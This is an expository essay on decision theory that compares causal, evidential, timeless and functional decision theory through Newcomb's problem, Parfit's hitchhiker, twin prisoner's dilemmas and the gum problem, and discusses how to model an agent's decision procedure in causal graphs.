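A one-boxer can deny that a fully informed agent should maximise actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the agent should instead maximise the value it would expect from an option if it knew every fact that its choice gives no evidence about. The contents of box B are not among these facts, so one-boxing has the higher value on this measure. Spencer and Wells test the proposal on another game, in which the agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expects it to take one of the boxes, she puts $100 in the other. If she expects it to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Spencer and Wells think taking box A is clearly the objectively best option, but Ahmed's measure ranks the envelope highest.

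This result is awkward for one-boxers, but they can accept it. The predictor in this game responds to the choice of an agent that cannot see into the boxes, and it is not obvious that such an agent should choose as one that can see into them would. Spencer and Wells's premise that the best option is the one that would pay most given what the boxes already contain is very close to what one-boxers dispute.

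### What the predictor responds to

Yudkowsky thinks that Gibbard and Harper misdescribe Newcomb's predictor. He imagines a different predictor, who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves box B empty for them, whatever they would choose. They do badly, but no choice could have helped them. Every agent in this problem takes both boxes, since nobody gains anything by leaving box A behind. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "she punishes two-boxers", not rational agents. An agent that takes only box B will find the million there, whether it chose by following a theory or because "B" is its favorite letter.

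Yudkowsky makes a similar reply to Joyce. The carrier who envies non-carriers wants different genes, which she couldn't get by changing how she makes decisions. Rachel, however, wishes only to be someone who refuses the $1,000. She doesn't need Irene's upbringing or opinions about decision theory, because anyone who would choose as Irene does gets the options Rachel envies.

This reply refutes the charge that the predictor is prejudiced against a way of thinking. But Rachel can still say that the psychologist had finished his work before she chose, and that refusing the money then would have cost her $1,000.

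The one-boxer's winnings in this problem are also weaker evidence against CDT than they seem. Weatherson argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which the first does better on average than the second, and he describes a problem with several successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Wells likewise constructs a problem in which the argument from riches counts against EDT. Yudkowsky's demand is less vulnerable to such examples than a defence of EDT would be, because it concerns a whole class of problems. But the choice of class needs its own justification, since a critic could suspect that he chose it because one-boxers do well in it.

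Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry himself. Agents make decisions so that their actions will have good effects. A predictor gives those decisions another effect, unrelated to this purpose, and a theory that caters to her might seem no better than one that caters to someone who pays people for their beliefs about the sky. Yudkowsky answers with a case in which the other effect arises without contrivance.

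### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's original version of the hitchhiker's story, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He has nothing to give the stranger now, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will break his promise. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert. If he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, he would have got home.

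The selfish driver in Yudkowsky's version wants to know only whether the man will pay, so the driver need not be testing anyone's rationality. Yudkowsky says that this driver could regard stranded people as sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when carried out of the desert while others produce nothing. Anyone who deals with other people faces predictions of this kind, since people treat us according to what they expect us to do.

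Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with larger stakes. The ride saves the agent from a death it counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If we take this to mean that she is right 99% of the time about each type of agent, the average results are:

Agents who pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

Agents who do not pay: 0.99 × 0 is never on offer to them, since the driver leaves them behind 99% of the time: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000

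Once it reaches the city, an agent following CDT compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and keeps the money. An agent following EDT does the same, because it already knows it has been rescued. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay.

The hitchhiker story answers the charge of artificiality, but it doesn't fit cleanly into the class of problems for which Yudkowsky built Gloria. That class covers only decisions that the agent is certain to face, and the hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay only if the driver rescues him. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that, because he already knows he is safe when he pays, his position is equivalent to a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, where the most common view is that one should take both. They suspect that people judge the two cases differently partly because a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays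 someone who saved his life.

If moral feeling explains why paying seems right, we may not need a new decision theory to account for it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, proposes building agents that follow CDT but care about more than their own gain. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will stay silent, and a blackmail victim with enough pride will refuse to pay. Likewise, a hitchhiker who minds breaking his word more than losing $1,000 will pay, and so will get his ride. Schwarz grants that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His method may well be a good way to build agents, but it changes what the agent wants, and Yudkowsky was asking how an agent can best get what it already wants.

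### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

The next argument for the demand appeals to CDT's own standards. Yudkowsky counts reflective inconsistency, the wish to replace one's own way of deciding, against a theory only in problems that do not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. He holds that Newcomb's problem is one of these, and that a CDT agent that cares only about money is reflectively inconsistent in it. The restriction excludes cases where the wish is no fault. For example, if someone credibly threatens to kill a parent's child unless the parent stops weighing consequences, a parent who can stop should do so. Reflective consistency is not always a merit either. An agent that values causal reasoning above any sum of money will never want to change, but only because it has put its theory among its goals.

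Such an agent is in the same position as Reena, the CDT agent who could make binding resolutions: its new rule will take account of predictions that the rewrite can still influence and ignore the rest. Suppose that it can rewrite itself at noon, and that next week it will play Newcomb's game once with each of two infallible predictors. The first examined it at 11 a.m. and has already filled her box or left it empty. The second will examine it at 1 p.m. The agent judges each possible successor by what installing it would bring about:

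- A successor that takes one box from the second predictor will cause her to fill it, and will collect $1,000,000 from her. A successor that takes both will collect $1,000.
- The first predictor's box will stay as it is, so a successor that takes both of her boxes will collect $1,000 more than one that takes only box B.

The agent therefore installs a successor that takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. The first predictor foresaw this, so the successor gets $1,000 from her. It gets $1,000,000 from the second, for a total of $1,001,000, whereas Gloria would get $2,000,000.

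The time of a prediction matters only because it usually determines whether the rewrite can still influence the prediction. If the second predictor relied on a brain scan from 11 a.m., the successor would take both of her boxes too.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same division in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a programmer can change one program after the copying, CDT recommends making it defect, because the change won't affect the other program. If she is writing a program that will later face its own copy, she should not make it follow CDT, because both copies would then defect and get 1 each instead of cooperating and getting 2 each.

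So the argument from self-rewriting supports less than the design requires. It gives a CDT agent reason to abandon its theory for predictions that have not yet been made, but no reason to adopt Gloria's way of deciding for predictions already made. Yudkowsky and Soares think the reason to abandon CDT is enough to disqualify it, because they expect a correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. They find it absurd that a parent might have to hide decision theory textbooks from a daughter in case she learned the correct theory and did worse.

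According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT gives this advice and hold that it is rational for an agent to change its mind in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a causal theorist can defend this. Cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational because it leads the predictor to fill the box. Acting on the disposition later is irrational because that act has no such effect. These judgments are consistent because they concern different acts with different consequences.

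Yudkowsky replies that an agent following EDT could make a similar excuse. In the soda problem, an EDT agent that could decide before drinking would commit to eating vanilla, because a choice made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. If it decides after drinking, it chooses chocolate. It could defend this difference by saying that early and late decisions provide different evidence about the soda. But the excuse looks weak, because eating vanilla leads to the same payment whenever the agent decides on it. Yudkowsky argues that CDT's excuse, that early and late decisions have different effects, is no better, because an agent that takes only box B gets the million whether it decided last week or just now.

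A causal theorist can answer that a decision should depend on what an act would cause, not on what it would be evidence for. This answer is coherent, but it restates CDT's original disagreement with EDT, so the dispute over reflective consistency has not produced a neutral test.

### Judging acts or ways of deciding

Both sides agree on what each agent in these examples receives, but they disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate acts in a given situation or ways of deciding across the situations an agent may meet.

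Schwarz considers a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Once the threat has arrived, someone who pays does far better than someone who refuses. But a blackmailer who can reliably predict people's responses will seldom threaten those who would refuse, so refusers tend to do better over their lives. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this advantage, and he describes the lifetime comparison as an engineer's question about which rule to build into an agent. He denies that it shows what someone should do after receiving the threat, when it is too late to avoid blackmail.

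The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conditional from nonconditional rationality. Conditional rationality takes an agent's circumstances as given, even if they result from its own mistakes, while nonconditional rationality takes account of those mistakes. An agent that takes both boxes may have prepared badly for Newcomb's problem but still choose well once it faces the problem.

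The encyclopedia reports two recent arguments for CDT, both of which favor judging acts in a given situation. Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, but this will persuade only those who already accept actual value as the right target. Michael Nielsen argued in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. This is consistent with the earlier example of a CDT agent that would pay up to $899,100 to avoid hearing whether the predictor would move first, because listening would have changed what the predictor did. The agent was paying to avoid that effect, not simply to remain ignorant.

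*Richness and rationality* (2018) argues that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate over CDT. That seems right if the debate is about which act is rational once the boxes are filled, because the argument depends on crediting an agent for the situations its way of deciding leads to. But someone designing an agent for a world with predictors has good reason to give that credit, whether or not the resulting choices are rational.

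Even the engineer's question does not always lead to Gloria's choice. Suppose a predictor has already studied an engineer's plans, forecast what the finished agent will do and filled the boxes accordingly. If the engineer follows CDT, she will build an agent that takes both boxes, because nothing she builds now can change their contents. To arrive at Gloria's choice, she would have to compare designs as though the forecast still depended on which one she picked. Defending Yudkowsky's demand therefore requires explaining how a forecast can depend on a later decision.

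## Putting the decision procedure into the causal model

To explain how a forecast can depend on a later decision, Yudkowsky starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. At the same moment on Tuesday, each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Before Tuesday, someone inspects both machines, transistor by transistor, and confirms that each will do the multiplication correctly. She has not worked out the answer, but a reliable source has told her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of 50%, and she is sure that both screens will show the same number.

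An ordinary causal graph cannot represent her beliefs. Suppose that both machines came from one factory:

Mongolian screen ← Mongolian calculator ← factory → Neptunian calculator → Neptunian screen

The inspector knows the state of both machines, which blocks the only path between their screens. The shared factory therefore can't explain a correlation for her, though it might for someone who knew nothing about the machines. Her remaining uncertainty about one screen should then be independent of her uncertainty about the other. The graph therefore implies that both screens will show 669,186 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, when the real probability is 50%. By the same reasoning, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that the inspector would not pay ten cents for it.

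If the machines were rolling dice, a complete inspection would remove the correlation. It fails to do so here because the missing information is a fact of arithmetic, which the inspector could work out from what she already knows if she took the time. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication itself:

Mongolian screen ← result of 678 × 987 → Neptunian screen

Each calculator still has an arrow to its own screen, since a faulty machine might display the wrong result. Nobody observes the new node directly, but anyone who sees one screen can infer the result and so predict the other screen. The model also works when calculators make errors. In an example from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, three slightly unreliable calculators compute the same product. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. We would treat each display as evidence about the true product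 and trust the majority.

Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies by imagining someone who must choose between being shot if the answer is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who can't work out the product in time will choose the first, and so treats the unknown product much like an unknown coin toss. Yudkowsky also denies that the node commits him to the view that abstract numbers cause screens to light up. The node represents a kind of uncertainty that behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need it.

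### The agent's own decision as a node

The next step is to treat a decision as the result of a computation. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a mind that runs as a program on hardware that can reproduce its workings exactly. At 7 a.m., the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, see which boxes it takes, and fill box B or leave it empty accordingly. At 8 a.m., the original Andy makes his choice. An observer who has inspected all of Andy's code at 7 a.m., but cannot work out what it will decide, is in the same position as the inspector of the calculators. She is unsure what either Andy will do and sure that both will do the same. Her graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation:

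box B ← simulated choice ← output of Andy's computation → choice at 8 a.m.

The forecast and the act both depend on the output of the same computation, so the forecast no longer has to depend on a later event. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, whether or not either influences the other. Their example is two pink calculators in different cities. The matching color is a coincidence, because if the buyer of one had chosen a green model, the other would still be pink. The matching answers to 6288 + 1048 are not a coincidence, because if the sum were different, every working calculator would display that different number.

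A predictor may be able to find Andy's answer without running an exact copy of his computation, just as the young Gauss could sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Perhaps it can ignore details such as the color of Andy's walls. If the predictor's shortcut provably gives the same output as Andy's computation, one node can represent both. If the shortcut is reliable but not provably equivalent, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns it a probability, a method he admits is somewhat ad hoc.

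Yudkowsky stresses that this graph only assigns probabilities, so drawing it does not commit anyone to taking one box. He adds that a causal theorist who watches Andy take one box will readily infer that the box is full. The disagreement begins when the causal theorist has to choose in Andy's place. CDT then cuts the arrow into the act and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent must imagine two faithful runs of the same computation giving different answers. Yudkowsky objects that the agent already knows this is impossible.

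He concedes that his own theory also involves impossible situations. A fixed program has only one possible output, so every option it rejects is impossible. But an agent that is still deciding does not know which options are impossible, whereas it can rule out a mismatch between the two runs from the start. A causal theorist can answer that interventions are supposed to break ordinary connections, just as pouring a bucket of water on the pavement breaks the usual connection between rain and wet pavement. The objection therefore identifies an oddity in CDT's comparison without refuting it.

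The oddity can cost the agent money, as in another of Yudkowsky's examples. Suppose box B was full in 63 of 100 earlier games, and a third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, returning $500 if it is. A CDT agent that gives box B a 63% chance of being full expects to gain 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 from the bet, so it presses the button. An accurate predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent loses the $100. To avoid the loss, the agent has to take account of its own decision before it has finished deciding.

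### Moving the intervention

Timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps CDT's method of comparing interventions but applies it to the new node. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words and puts off a formal statement, because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the core of it:

1. Draw a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, among them the computation the agent is now running.
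2. Condition on what the agent knows about the starting state of that computation. This accounts for the influences, such as upbringing, that made it the computation it is.
3. For each available choice *a*, set the output node to *a* and recompute everything downstream, including other runs of the same computation and predictions based on it.
4. Output the choice with the highest expected utility.

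In the notation used for the older theories, the agent maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(this computation outputs a)) × U(o).

In Altair's shorter formalisation, all three theories use the same formula for expected utility but differ in what they do to the network first. EDT leaves it unchanged. CDT cuts the arrows into the node for the physical act. TDT first groups all nodes that result from the same calculation and gives each group a shared parent. It then treats the parent of its own act as the decision and cuts any arrows into that parent.

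Functional decision theory (FDT) states the same idea in terms of functions. An agent's decision function takes its beliefs and observations and returns a choice. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, *x* what it has observed and V the utility of the outcome, with E for expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules as follows:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

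FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

CDT intervenes on a variable for what the agent's body does, while FDT intervenes on a variable, written "FDT(P, G, x)", for what the decision function returns given these inputs. CDT conditions its probabilities on the observation *x*, but FDT makes *x* an input to the function, which matters when the agent sees something relevant before choosing. The FDT variable is part of the agent's model, and the model is itself one of the function's inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this circularity is harmless because an agent can have a variable for the answer without knowing the answer, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

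Pearl designed the "do" operation for physical causes. To use it on a mathematical fact, FDT needs a graph that already contains the right arrows out of that fact, because nobody has defined a general operation for making a false mathematical sentence true.

### Newcomb's problem, the twins and the gum

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the decision function has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting its output to "only box B" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "both boxes" lowers that chance to 1%. The expected utilities are therefore the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Gloria would get these figures from the map she is given, but FDT derives them from the arrows.

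Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that an FDT agent who foresees taking one box is 99% sure that box B is full, and so might seem to have every reason to take both. They reply that the agent evaluates "both boxes" by asking what would be the case if its decision function returned that answer, rather than by adding $1,000 to what it now expects. If the function did return "both boxes", box B would probably be empty. The agent holds fixed the link between its decision function and the prediction, so the prediction varies with the function's output, whereas CDT holds the prediction itself fixed.

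A prisoner's dilemma between twins makes the shared function easier to see. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two agents who reason in exactly the same way choose in separate rooms, and each knows this about the other. The table gives the first agent's payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

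An agent following CDT assigns some probability *p* to its twin cooperating and holds *p* fixed whichever act it considers. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000*p* and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so both twins defect and get $1,000. For an agent following FDT, one function determines both acts, so the agent compares $1,000,000 if both cooperate with $1,000 if both defect, and both twins cooperate. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent.

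EDT cooperates too, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate. EDT and FDT differ on the gum problem. In FDT's model, arrows run from the decision function to chewing and from chewing to abscesses, but none runs from the function to the CGTA gene, because the gene does not compute or predict what anyone will decide. If half the population carries the gene, setting the function's output to "chew" leaves the agent's probability of having it at one half.

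| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: only box B | 1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | $11,000 |
| Twins: cooperate | 1,000,000p | $1,000,000 |
| Twins: defect | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Gum: risk of death if it chews | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Gum: risk of death if it abstains | 55% | 55% |

Here *p* is the CDT agent's fixed probability that box B is full or that the twin cooperates.

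This treatment of the gum problem also covers the case that caused trouble earlier, where the gene fully determines who chews. Yudkowsky supposes that carriers run a decision computation that leads them to chew, and that people without the gene run a different one that leads them to avoid gum. The gene determines which computation a person runs but cannot change the output of either, so it counts as a background fact even though no carrier abstains.

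Yudkowsky and Soares model the smoking version in a similar way. The lesion gives people a taste for smoking and so a different decision function, and the agent cannot tell which function controls its body. To apply their calculation to the gum, suppose the agent is evaluating the carriers' function and gives itself a probability *g* of having the gene. If it has the gene, the output "chew" lowers its risk of death from 99% to 89%. If it does not, the other function controls what it does, and this output makes no difference. Chewing is therefore better by 10*g* percentage points. Under CDT, which intervenes on the act itself, the advantage is 3 + 7*g* points, so both theories recommend chewing.

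Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless advise philosophers to abandon the smoking problem. It requires agents who do not know their own desires, and they think it treats EDT unfairly. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion to deter them. FDT's success here is therefore weak evidence that it improves on EDT, though it does show that a theory can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without also recommending against smoking.

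### When the three theories agree

The design requires a new theory to agree with CDT when only actions matter. Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which CDT, EDT and FDT all coincide. According to the graph, every correlation between the act and another variable must exist because the act causes it. The one permitted exception is the act's link to the decision function, on which it may depend. When the condition holds and the agent has observed nothing special,

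E[V | a] = E[V | do(a)] = E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

The reasoning takes two steps. Under the condition, everything that bears on the agent's utility and varies with its choice lies on a single path:

output of the function → act → consequences → utility

Learning that the agent has done *a* reveals something about the function, but the function affects utility only through the act, which is already known. Conditioning on *a* therefore gives the same expected utility as intervening to bring *a* about. Setting the function's output to *a* also gives the same expected utility, because it makes the agent do *a* and otherwise changes only what follows from the act. If an agent is choosing between a button that pays $1,000 and one that pays $10,000, the comparison is between $1,000 and $10,000 under all three theories.

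Agreement with CDT alone requires a weaker condition. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, observes that FDT behaves just like CDT if the agent's act is the only variable that depends on its decision function. The gum problem meets this condition but not the stricter one, because the gene correlates with chewing but is not caused by it. Even Topper's condition is stronger than the design needs. If a predictor writes her forecast in a diary that nobody reads, the forecast also depends on the function but does not affect the payoff. FDT and CDT can differ only if the function's output can affect the payoff other than through the act. This is impossible in an action-determined problem with a single decision, so FDT chooses as CDT does.

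This result assumes that each act being compared has a probability above zero, as EDT always requires, and that the act matches the function's output. Suppose that, with probability *e*, a seizure makes the agent do the opposite of what it decided. If the two acts are worth *v* and *w*, their expected values under CDT differ by v − w, while those of the two outputs under FDT differ by (1 − 2e)(v − w). The ranking stays the same as long as *e* is below one half, but the two theories' expected values are no longer equal.

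The restriction to a single decision is also necessary. Suppose an agent with no memory goes left or right on Monday and faces the same choice on Tuesday. It gets $10 if it goes left both times, $5 if it goes right both times, and nothing otherwise. The outcome depends only on its acts, so the problem is action-determined. If the agent expects to go right on the other day, under CDT it should go right today, because going left would earn nothing. Under FDT it should go left, because the same function with the same input determines its choice on both days. So FDT does not reduce to CDT on every action-determined problem, and in this one it can earn more.

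The most important assumption is that the graph is right. The equality holds between quantities computed from the agent's model, so it cannot show that the model fits the world. If someone leaves out the arrow from the decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, FDT will recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, and the agent will win just as little. The proof establishes that moving the intervention makes no difference when the function affects the payoff only through the act, but it does not give the agent a way to recognise such situations.

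### A predictor who sometimes runs the agent's computation

Many problems fall between these extremes. Suppose that, with probability *r*, Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's own computation and fills box B if the output is "only box B". Otherwise, she tosses a fair coin and fills the box if it lands heads. Yudkowsky would represent this with a "gating variable", whose value determines whether the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction is active. FDT averages over the two possibilities:

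Only box B: r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 500,000 = 500,000 + 500,000r

Both boxes: r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 501,000 = 501,000 − 500,000r

Taking only box B is better when 1,000,000r > 1,000, or r > 0.001.

| r | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When *r* is zero, FDT agrees with CDT. As *r* grows, FDT's advantage for one-boxing rises steadily from −$1,000, without a jump at the point where the problem stops being action-determined. CDT prefers taking both boxes by $1,000 at every value of *r*. An FDT agent does not need to classify the problem, because it performs the same calculation whatever the value of *r*.

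This threshold is equivalent to the one Gloria uses, because a predictor of this kind is right with probability r + (1 − r)/2, which equals 50.05% when *r* is 0.001. The threshold is the same even if the coin is biased. If the predictor fills the box with probability *c* whenever she does not run the computation, that adds (1 − r) × c × 1,000,000 to both sums, so the difference between them is still r × 1,000,000 − 1,000.

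The mixed case relies on the account of an imperfect predictor that *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* criticised. FDT doesn't need that account, because Gloria's condition for a predictor with different success rates on one-boxers and two-boxers also applies here. But if the predictor is more accurate for some ways of thinking than others, the agent needs the success rates for its own decision function, and statistics about other people may not provide them.

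Altair analyses the prisoner's dilemma similarly. The opponent's act has two possible sources, a node for TDT and a node for whatever other procedure the opponent might be using. Once the TDT node has an arrow to both players, defecting is no longer automatically better, and the better choice depends on how likely the opponent is to choose as the agent does. Altair states the condition only in general terms, but we can work it out for particular payoffs. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's procedure with probability *r* and otherwise acts independently of it. With the twins' payoffs above, cooperation is again better when *r* exceeds 0.001. Topper uses a dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player 1. Cooperating gains 6*r* through the link between the players and loses 3, so *r* must exceed one half for cooperation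 to be better.

If the opponent always cooperates, *r* is zero and the agent defects. The agent cooperates with a similar opponent only because its own output affects what the opponent does. The theory doesn't make it repay kindness or value fairness.

### Choosing a rule and choosing an output

A causal model can include the agent's way of deciding without leading to FDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* includes variables for the theory an agent follows and for the agent's own model of the world. An equation gives the act that each theory recommends to an agent with that model. The purpose is to evaluate theories from outside. An analyst imagines intervening to make everyone in a population follow a given theory, perhaps through education, and asks how well they would do. In FDT, by contrast, the agent itself intervenes on the output of its own decision function in order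 to choose.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a framework for comparing such choices. A mechanised graph adds, for each ordinary variable, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. For a decision, this second variable is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the decision directly and affects the prediction through the predictor's method. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on it, and FDT intervenes on the rule.

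An intervention on a decision rule can be physical or logical. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma run identical source code, which a compiler turns into a working decision rule for each twin. A physical intervention changes the compiled rule in one twin but not the other, so in the graph the code is a common cause of two separate rules. A logical intervention, the kind FDT uses, changes what the code compiles to everywhere, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's.

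MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by whether they condition, intervene physically or intervene logically, and by whether they are "updateful" or "updateless". An updateful theory selects an act in light of what the agent has observed. An updateless theory selects a whole rule and ignores the observation when comparing rules. This distinction matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The classification yields six theories:

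| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT shows why the new node must represent the output of a function. An agent using it takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the causal graph has a physical arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction, but defects against a twin because no physical arrow connects their two rules. So choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to secure cooperation. Altair reports a similar limitation in earlier work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who added nodes for an agent's intentions to causal graphs but did not obtain cooperation in the one-shot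 prisoner's dilemma.

Even updateless CDT's success in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If she compiled and ran her own copy of the agent's source code, a physical intervention on the agent's rule would not change her prediction, just as it would not change the twin's rule. Updateless CDT would then take both boxes. FDT would still take only one, because the agent's rule and the predictor's copy are compiled from the same code. FDT's advantage in such cases depends on having the logical arrows in the graph, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover them by observation and experiment.

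## Deciding what depends on the decision

Yudkowsky and Soares give FDT a finished graph and leave open how an agent could construct one, which they call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. An error in one arrow can change FDT's answer. Omitting an arrow gave CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, and adding a wrong one can give EDT's answer in the gum problem. If someone mistakenly draws an arrow from the decision function to the CGTA gene, so that the probability of having the gene is 90% when the output is "chew" and 10% when it is "abstain", FDT calculates the same risks of death as EDT, 80.9% for chewing and 19.8% for abstaining, and avoids the gum. If a designer picks the arrows to fit the answers she already favors, those answers do not come from the theory.

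William MacAskill concludes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT is so far only a "promissory note". Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, replies that CDT also takes its graph as given. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to FDT, because Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. But Demski doubts that causal arrows are always easier to find than FDT's. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might readily infer that it controls the other player's moves, but find it harder to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other.

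Experiments can help settle what depends on a decision, but causal and timeless decision theorists propose different ones. In Yudkowsky's telling, the causal theorist wants a force unknown to the predictor to press the button for the agent, which would leave the contents of box B unchanged. The timeless theorist wants the agent to decide differently "just one time for curiosity" and see what is in the box. Both results follow from FDT's graph, because the outside force changes only the act, while the agent's change of mind also changes the forecast. The timeless theorist's experiment would also distinguish a predictor from a gene. If abscesses were a daily nuisance instead of a fatal illness, someone without the gene could chew gum for a few months and find that abscesses became rarer, which would show that deciding to chew had not given them the gene. However, an agent choosing out of curiosity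 may not be running the computation it would run for a million dollars, and if a gene completely fixes the choice, nobody can carry out the trial.

Let *a* be the chance that box B is full if the agent's function returns "only box B", and *b* the chance if it returns "both boxes". The difference a − b measures how strongly the forecast depends on the decision. Taking only box B has an expected advantage of 1,000,000(a − b) − 1,000, so it is the better choice when a − b > 0.001. A predictor can be accurate even when its forecast doesn't depend on the decision. If 90% of people take only box B, a predictor who forecasts that choice for everybody is right 90% of the time, but a − b is zero.

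### Copies, models and people who think alike

For an exact copy that faces the same inputs, a − b is 1. The inputs matter because the same program can give different answers to different questions. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, whose inputs are all specified. Suppose Andy, the mind that runs as a program, sits in a green room while his copies sit in rooms of other colors. Strictly speaking, they perform different computations, but the color gives Andy no reason to prefer one box or two, so we would still expect their choices to match. We would be less confident if Andy knew that only the real Andy had green walls. So even with copies, drawing the graph requires some knowledge of which inputs affect the decision.

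A predictor with a rough model forecasts Andy's choice without running his computation. Yudkowsky still draws an arrow from the computation to her forecast, because changing the computation would lead her to change her model, but changing her model would not alter what Andy does. He compares her method to the Rabin–Miller test, a quick check of whether a number is prime. A number that is not prime passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes five independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/1,024. A shortcut can therefore track a mathematical fact closely without being infallible. The test has a proven limit on its errors, but the predictor's accuracy has to be estimated from her track record. An agent that always takes one box will learn *a* from its own games but never observe *b*.

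The problem becomes harder when two people merely reason alike. Yudkowsky imagines Mary asking whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asking whether Norman should. If we replace each name with "I", they are asking the same question, and he represents both with one computation. FDT's equation is stricter, because its variable for the function's output is specific to the agent's beliefs, graph and observations, and no two people share all of these. Connecting Mary to Norman therefore requires another rule for how changing the output for one set of inputs would affect the output for another. Levinstein and Soares defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* but acknowledge that fully specifying it requires a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

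Schwarz gives an example in which FDT's recommendation depends on that missing theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them.

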